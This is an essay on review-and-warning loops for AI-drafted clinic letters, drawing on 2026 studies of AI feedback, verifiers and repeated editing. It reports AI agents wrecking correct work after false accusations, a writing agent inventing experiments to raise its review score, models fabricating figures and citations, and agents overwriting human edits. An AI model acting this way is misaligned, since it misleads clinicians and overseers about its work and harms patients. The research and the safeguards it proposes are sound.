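Doctors need to be able to override warnings because many are wrong (94 of the 142 in the earlier example of 1,000 edited passages). But an override can also release a wrong dose, so the reason for it matters. A colleague can verify "I raised the dose today" but not "OK". The reasons are also useful in bulk. If doctors override nearly every warning of one type, the clinic should repair or drop that rule.

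Withdrawal doesn't have to cover the whole text. The doctor could cut one sentence, or write "dose to be confirmed" and send the rest.

### How much a warning should say

The best evidence comes from tests of AI systems rather than doctors. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replayed 300 medical cases in stages for up to seven AI systems. Most of the cases were hospital admissions of heart patients. At each stage, a system saw only the evidence available by then and recommended tests, treatment and whether to send the patient home. An LLM judge identified the first serious error in each run. The researchers then restarted the run from that error several times, changing only the feedback.

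Annotators with clinical backgrounds rated the results for 150 of these errors without knowing which feedback the system had received. Senior physicians settled the larger disagreements.

| Feedback after the error | Error resolved at the next stage | New potentially unsafe problem within two stages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 16.0% |
| "Not accepted, reconsider" | 24.8% | 19.7% |
| Structured correction | 73.6% | 30.2% |

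A rejection without an explanation resolved almost none of the errors. Stating the problem, the right action and the reason for it in ordinary prose resolved 72.6% of them, about as many as a structured correction with the same content.

The last column counts only problems unrelated to the original error. These were more common with structured corrections than with bare rejections, by 10.5 percentage points, though the size of the gap is uncertain (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 19.1). Only 39.6% of the runs with a structured correction ended with the error gone, a defensible decision and no new unsafe problem.

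A language model drafted the corrections from the judge's description of the error and the evidence available when the error occurred. The annotators rated 72% of the corrections clinically valid and judged that 9% carried a risk of their own. Chen and colleagues conclude that the new problems rarely came from a faulty correction. They suspect that the systems kept following a correction after newer test results had made it outdated. Claims unsupported by the current evidence made up 21% of the new problems after a structured correction and 13% after a bare rejection. This is consistent with their explanation but doesn't prove it.

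This risk should be smaller for letters, because test results don't usually arrive between two rounds of corrections. The case for specific warnings applies more readily. A doctor who reads "letter: 10 mg, medication record: 5 mg" can fix the mismatch in seconds instead of searching the whole letter, as they would have to after reading only "check failed".

In the audit, human raters confirmed an error in only 84 of the 150 cases the judge had flagged, which suggests that many flags were false alarms. In those 84 cases, structured corrections still resolved 54 percentage points more of the errors than bare rejections did, but they also caused 11 points more new harm.

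Asking a second person may not settle a disagreement about clinical judgement. In a pilot, ten annotators rated the same 50 errors and agreed poorly on whether a decision contained an error (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.28, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed less on whether it could do moderate or severe harm (0.16). A second person is more useful for checking a dose, because it can be compared with the record.

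Escalating only the disputed decisions seems to work reasonably well. In the audit of complete cases, three people rated each decision, and 23% of the decisions went to a senior physician because the ratings were far apart or somebody raised a dispute. Senior physicians also reviewed a random tenth of the rest and switched only 2% of those between acceptable and unacceptable or between safe and unsafe.

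### Sending a false alarm back to a model

A model that receives the warning about the swollen knee has the transcript but can't examine the patient. The easiest way for it to satisfy the check is to delete the sentence.

*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents in this position on 365 tasks. Each task begins with correct work. A message then wrongly blames that work for a later problem, and the agent can't access the facts that would settle the matter. The agent should leave the work alone and ask for evidence. In one task, an infrastructure manager blames a website's security certificate for a fault. GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged that removing the certificate's entry would disable secure connections, then removed it anyway.

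The 14 models damaged correct work at rates ranging from 12.5% of runs for Claude Sonnet 5 to 60.1% for MiniMax-M2.7. Stronger models often did so after finding the evidence supporting the existing work. Models also damaged work they had just verified themselves.

These rates are much higher than those in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, where correct code still passed after about 98% of the needless repair rounds. This is probably partly because a coding agent can run its code and see that it works, whereas Mao and colleagues chose tasks in which no local test could show whether the accusation was true. The swollen knee case is more like the tasks Mao and colleagues chose.

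They also tried three safeguards on two of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3, which together damaged correct work in 41.9% of runs without any:

- An instruction to demand new, checkable evidence before undoing verified work cut the rate to 13.2%.
- A gate that held back every irreversible action until the agent cited such evidence, or a user confirmed the action again, cut it to 11.9%.
- A gate that closed only when the transcript showed signs of a false confession or neglected evidence cut it to 10.8%.

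The earlier 142 warnings show what is at stake. Suppose a clinic sends them all to a model that repairs 73.6% of the 48 real errors, the rate from the clinical audit, and damages the 94 correct passages at the rates that Mao and colleagues measured:

| Rate of damage to correct passages | Errors repaired | Correct passages damaged |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% (best of the 14 models) | 35 | 12 |
| 41.9% (two models, no safeguard) | 35 | 39 |
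| 10.8% (the same two models, best safeguard) | 35 | 10 |
| 60.1% (worst of the 14 models) | 35 | 56 |

In two of the four rows, the clinic ends up with more errors than it started with. The rates come from tasks very unlike letters, so the table is only an illustration. Its figures also hold only if the safeguards don't affect real repairs, which is untested because every accusation in the experiment was false.

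Even an ordinary verifier can make results worse when the writer is good. *When Jev Helps and Hurts* (2026) added a separate verifier, Jev, to AI agents working on spreadsheets. Jev raised the success rate of a small model, GPT-5.4 mini, from 60.0% to 66.4%, but lowered the rates of the other five models, including GPT-6.1 Sol's, which fell from 87.9% to 81.1%. In one of GPT-6.1 Sol's tasks, Jev rejected a spreadsheet because of cells that were meant to be blank.

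When a check flags a draft, the model doing the revision has to decide whether the check or the draft is right. Ekekezie (2026), in *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?*, built examples in which a word such as "previous" could refer to two things, and either the drafting model or the grading model had read it correctly. Six models, run at various levels of reasoning effort, judged which reading was right. Their balanced accuracy ranged from 16%, far worse than guessing, to nearly perfect. A clinic that wants a model to settle these disagreements would have to test that model, at the reasoning effort it will use, on warnings that include false ones.

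### Asking a model to look again

Some systems skip the warning and ask the model to review its own answer. Without new information, this often fails. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) traces the finding to a 2024 study by Huang and colleagues, in which models failed to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. More capable models don't necessarily do better. According to *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), Li found that weaker models corrected a larger share of their own errors than stronger ones did, because the errors that strong models still make are more fundamental.

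*Why Didn't It Check?* (2026) isolated the role of evidence in a small experiment, using cases in which a Qwen model with access to tools had made a claim it had no grounds for. The model changed every claim when researchers gave it evidence that settled the question, but none when they gave it a matching reply that contained no information. The experiment covered one model on artificial tasks, and a Gemma model in the same study never made the error, so the result is limited evidence of how often this happens elsewhere.

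Asking the model several times doesn't supply the missing evidence. In a review of 116 works, *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Huang (2026) points out that a model checking itself still relies on the same knowledge, and that agreement among its repeated answers is not independent confirmation. A model that had wrongly learned that Mr Hall's dose was 10 mg could confirm that dose every time it was asked.

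Huang also notes that an edit can be well supported and still change what the writer meant. If the check flags "tolerates it well" as unsupported, a model could replace it with "takes it once a day". The new wording would pass the check but omit the doctor's observation about side effects.

### Edits that a model undoes or repeats

The risks grow when the AI system can also act on the letter it writes. LangChain, which makes widely used software for building AI agents, lets a developer pause an agent before it takes an action such as writing a file or changing a database. A person can then approve the action, edit its details, reject it with feedback, or answer a question from the agent.

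Its documentation advises reviewers to edit conservatively, because large changes may cause the model to re-evaluate its approach and run the action several times or do something unexpected. This is probably because the agent's history still contains its original plan, so the model treats the result of the edited action as a mistake to correct. The documentation gives no figures for how often large edits cause these problems.

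Suppose an agent proposes to send Mr Hall's letter with "right knee" in it, and the doctor changes this to "left knee" at the approval screen. If the agent then detects that the sent letter differs from its draft and sends the draft too, the physiotherapist has two letters about different knees. LangChain tries to prevent this by adding a note for the model to the result, stating that a human reviewer replaced the action. The note is on by default, but developers can switch it off.

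The documentation describes several other ways for a reviewer's decision to go astray:

- A reviewer who refuses an action by typing a reply, instead of choosing "reject", produces a message that the model receives as a successful result.
- A developer can write a rule that decides which actions need review. The software applies the rule again after the reviewer answers, and if the rule now gives a different result, the action goes ahead even if the reviewer rejected it.
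- If a reviewer sends several answers together and one is invalid, some of the approved actions can run while still appearing to be pending. Answering them again runs them twice.

A clinic can guard against duplicate letters by having its mail system, rather than the agent, record which letters have been sent. The system would send a letter only if its hash matches that of the approved version, and only once.

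An agent can also erase an edit without reacting to it. *RevGuard* (2026) describes a case in which someone tells an agent to retitle a paper, and a co-author rewrites one section before the agent finishes. The agent then saves the whole file as it first read it, with the new title, and the co-author's work disappears. Nothing looks wrong, because the title is right and the document still compiles. *RevGuard* proposes tying each edit to a particular version of the document and having fixed rules decide whether to allow it. In a clinic, the system could refuse to save a model's repair if the letter's hash had changed since the model read it.

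Some agents respond to feedback by writing a new report instead of editing the old one. *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback* (2026) describes a research agent that plans, searches and writes from scratch each time. A correction from the first round survives only if the agent happens to get the same point right again. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) found that agents of this kind were unreliable at revising reports over several turns, and that their reports covered less of the required material after a revision.

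### Twenty rounds of AI editing

Repeated editing by a model can damage a document even when every instruction is reasonable. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured this with pairs of instructions in which the second undoes the first. In one pair, the model splits a charity's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merges the files back into one in date order. A perfect model would reproduce the original accounts, so any difference is damage.

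They tested 19 models on real documents from 52 fields, including recipes, subtitles and computer code. Each run chained ten of these round trips, or 20 edits, and each edit took place in a fresh session. The scores show how much of the original document survived, by measures designed for each field:

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% |
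| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% |

The top three models lost about 25% on average, while all 19 averaged a loss of about half. The damage slowed in longer runs but never stopped. After 100 edits, GPT 5.4 had kept less than 60%. Giving four of the models tools for reading, writing and running code made their results slightly worse.

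About 80% of the loss came from occasional round trips in which the score fell by at least ten points, while many others did almost no harm. Several successful rounds are therefore poor evidence that the next one will be safe. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly kept it but introduced errors, which a reader is less likely to notice than missing text.

Repairing a clinic letter in two rounds is much easier than making the benchmark's edits, which reorganised whole documents. GPT 5.4 also did much better on shorter documents. After 20 edits, it kept 91.4% of documents of about 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), but only 59.9% of those with 10,000. Mr Hall's letter has fewer than 100 tokens. Models are also improving fast. GPT 5.4 came out 16 months after the tested version of GPT 4o, and stronger models have followed since the study appeared in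 April 2026.

The uneven pattern of damage matters more for a review loop than the percentages. After each repair by a model, the system should compare the whole text with the previous version, including the passages that had no warnings, using a program rather than a model where possible. When Laban and colleagues had GPT 5.4 judge how similar two versions were, its scores agreed only moderately with their field-by-field comparison.

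### Inventing support to pass the check

When a check flags a claim as unsupported, a model may make up the support. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes this happening in a system that runs experiments and writes papers about them. When an AI reviewer commented that a paper had too few ablation studies (experiments that remove one part of a method to see how much it matters), the writing agent often invented some. The paper's review score, which was the only check in the loop, then went up.

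The researchers tried two remedies. They told the writing agent never to invent data when the feedback asked for an experiment it didn't have, and they gave it the actual experimental results. They found access to the results particularly important.

*Paper Pilot* includes a more controlled test. Models received a small table of results and had to write up five findings, some of which the table couldn't support. Under ordinary instructions, GPT-4o mini invented a number for every unsupported finding and GPT-5.2 did so for 73% of them. Neither model pointed out a gap. With instructions to mark missing information as "TBD", the rates fell to 27% for GPT-4o mini and zero for GPT-5.2.

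Asking a model for sources carries a similar risk. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to open-weight models, with and without a request for citations. Some were base models, which have only learned to predict text, and others had been post-trained to act as assistants. The request sharply raised the rate of fabricated citations in the post-trained models and lowered it in the three original base models. The two effects differed by 47.8 percentage points.

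Naboulsi asks whether training had rewarded the models for looking well sourced and answers "possibly, but not proven", since the models may have just been following instructions. The cause matters little to a clinic or a law firm, because either way it is dangerous to tell a model to "add a source" when it has none.

Checks that count citations can miss unsupported claims. *SourceMinds at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) describes a system that writes fact-checking articles and sends a draft for revision if it has fewer than three citations, uses fewer than two sources or contains a substantial factual sentence without a citation. The revision instructions sensibly let the model rewrite the sentence, replace the citation or remove the claim. But a draft that passes all three tests skips revision, even if none of its citations supports the sentence it is attached to.

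There is much less evidence about people. The closest example is the lawyers who replaced invented cases with real ones that had similar names, but they had found the problem themselves, without an automated check. A busy doctor might type "examined today" to clear a warning without having examined anything. This is an inference from how people treat other compulsory boxes, but it is plausible, and a good reason to make cutting the flagged sentence at least as easy as defending it.

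### Warnings that nobody returns to

A system can also fail by stopping too early. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulated checks on SNAP, the American programme that helps poor households buy food. From October 2027, states whose payment errors reach 6% of benefits will have to pay part of the cost. In the simulation, an AI system flags possible errors before the first payment, and an experienced staff member reviews each flag.

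The simulation assumes that the AI system flags 80% of the errors that are visible in the paperwork, and that review corrects 80% of the real errors it flags. Out of 100 visible errors, then:

- 64 get flagged and corrected
- 16 get flagged, but the correction fails
- 20 never get a flag.

The simulation also assumes that nobody searches a case again once staff have reviewed its flags. The 16 failed corrections therefore remain, along with any unflagged errors in the same cases. Similarly, Mr Hall's first letter went out with one warning cleared and a new mistake two sentences later.

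Combining AI flags with a statistical risk score brought error rates below 6% in 26 of the 27 states and districts where they had been high. The exception was Washington, D.C., which needed to remove about 57% of its error dollars and removed 55%. Chohlas-Wood attributes the shortfall partly to this rule, under which flagged cases were not searched further, and partly to missed errors and cases that had no risk score.

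In another version, however, staff took all cases in order of risk and also searched the unflagged parts of flagged cases. For the same staff time, that version generally left more errors uncorrected, presumably because staff got through fewer cases. All these results follow from the assumptions, and no state has yet shown that an AI system can flag SNAP errors this well.

The same figures suggest how many rounds are worthwhile. If staff retried the 16 failed corrections with the same 80% success rate, they would fix about 13. A third attempt would fix about 3 more. Second attempts would probably succeed less often than this, since errors that survive one attempt tend to be harder to fix. Further rounds also give reviewers more chances to add errors, which is why the number of errors levels off above zero with repeated correction.

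### A procedure that ends

Two rounds with the reviewer, followed by a decision from somebody else, would capture most of the benefit. For a clinic letter, the procedure could look like this:

1. The system locks the edited letter and checks all of it. Each warning shows the passage, the conflicting evidence if there is any, and where the system looked if it found none.
2. The reviewer answers each warning. She can correct the passage, attach evidence, cut it, mark it as unconfirmed, or override the warning with a reason.
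3. The system checks the whole of the new version. It doesn't repeat a warning she has already answered unless the passage or the source has changed.
4. If any warnings remain, she gets one more round, and the system checks the letter a final time.
5. If a warning is still open after that, or if she hasn't answered by the deadline, the letter goes to a named colleague with access to the source. The colleague corrects the passage, cuts it, overrides the warning or withdraws the letter.

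Every letter then ends in one of three states: released with no open warnings, released with a signed override, or withdrawn. Each withdrawn letter needs a named person to write a replacement or phone the recipient. Otherwise Mr Hall's referral is lost, and the system records only that it stopped a faulty letter.

A model can help at the second step by suggesting a correction, as long as it receives the source, changes only the flagged passage and leaves the doctor to accept or reject the suggestion. It should not respond to warnings for her, because it has no access to the information about the knee.

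Mr Hall's doctor attaches a note saying she felt fluid around the joint, which resolves the warning about the swelling. She also tries to correct the dose but, in a hurry, replaces "10" with "50". The second check compares the new figure with the medication record and gives another warning. She changes the dose to 5 mg, the last check finds no problems, and the letter goes out. If she had left for the day after typing "50", the colleague on duty would have seen 50 mg in the letter and 5 mg in the record, and could have corrected the dose or phoned her.
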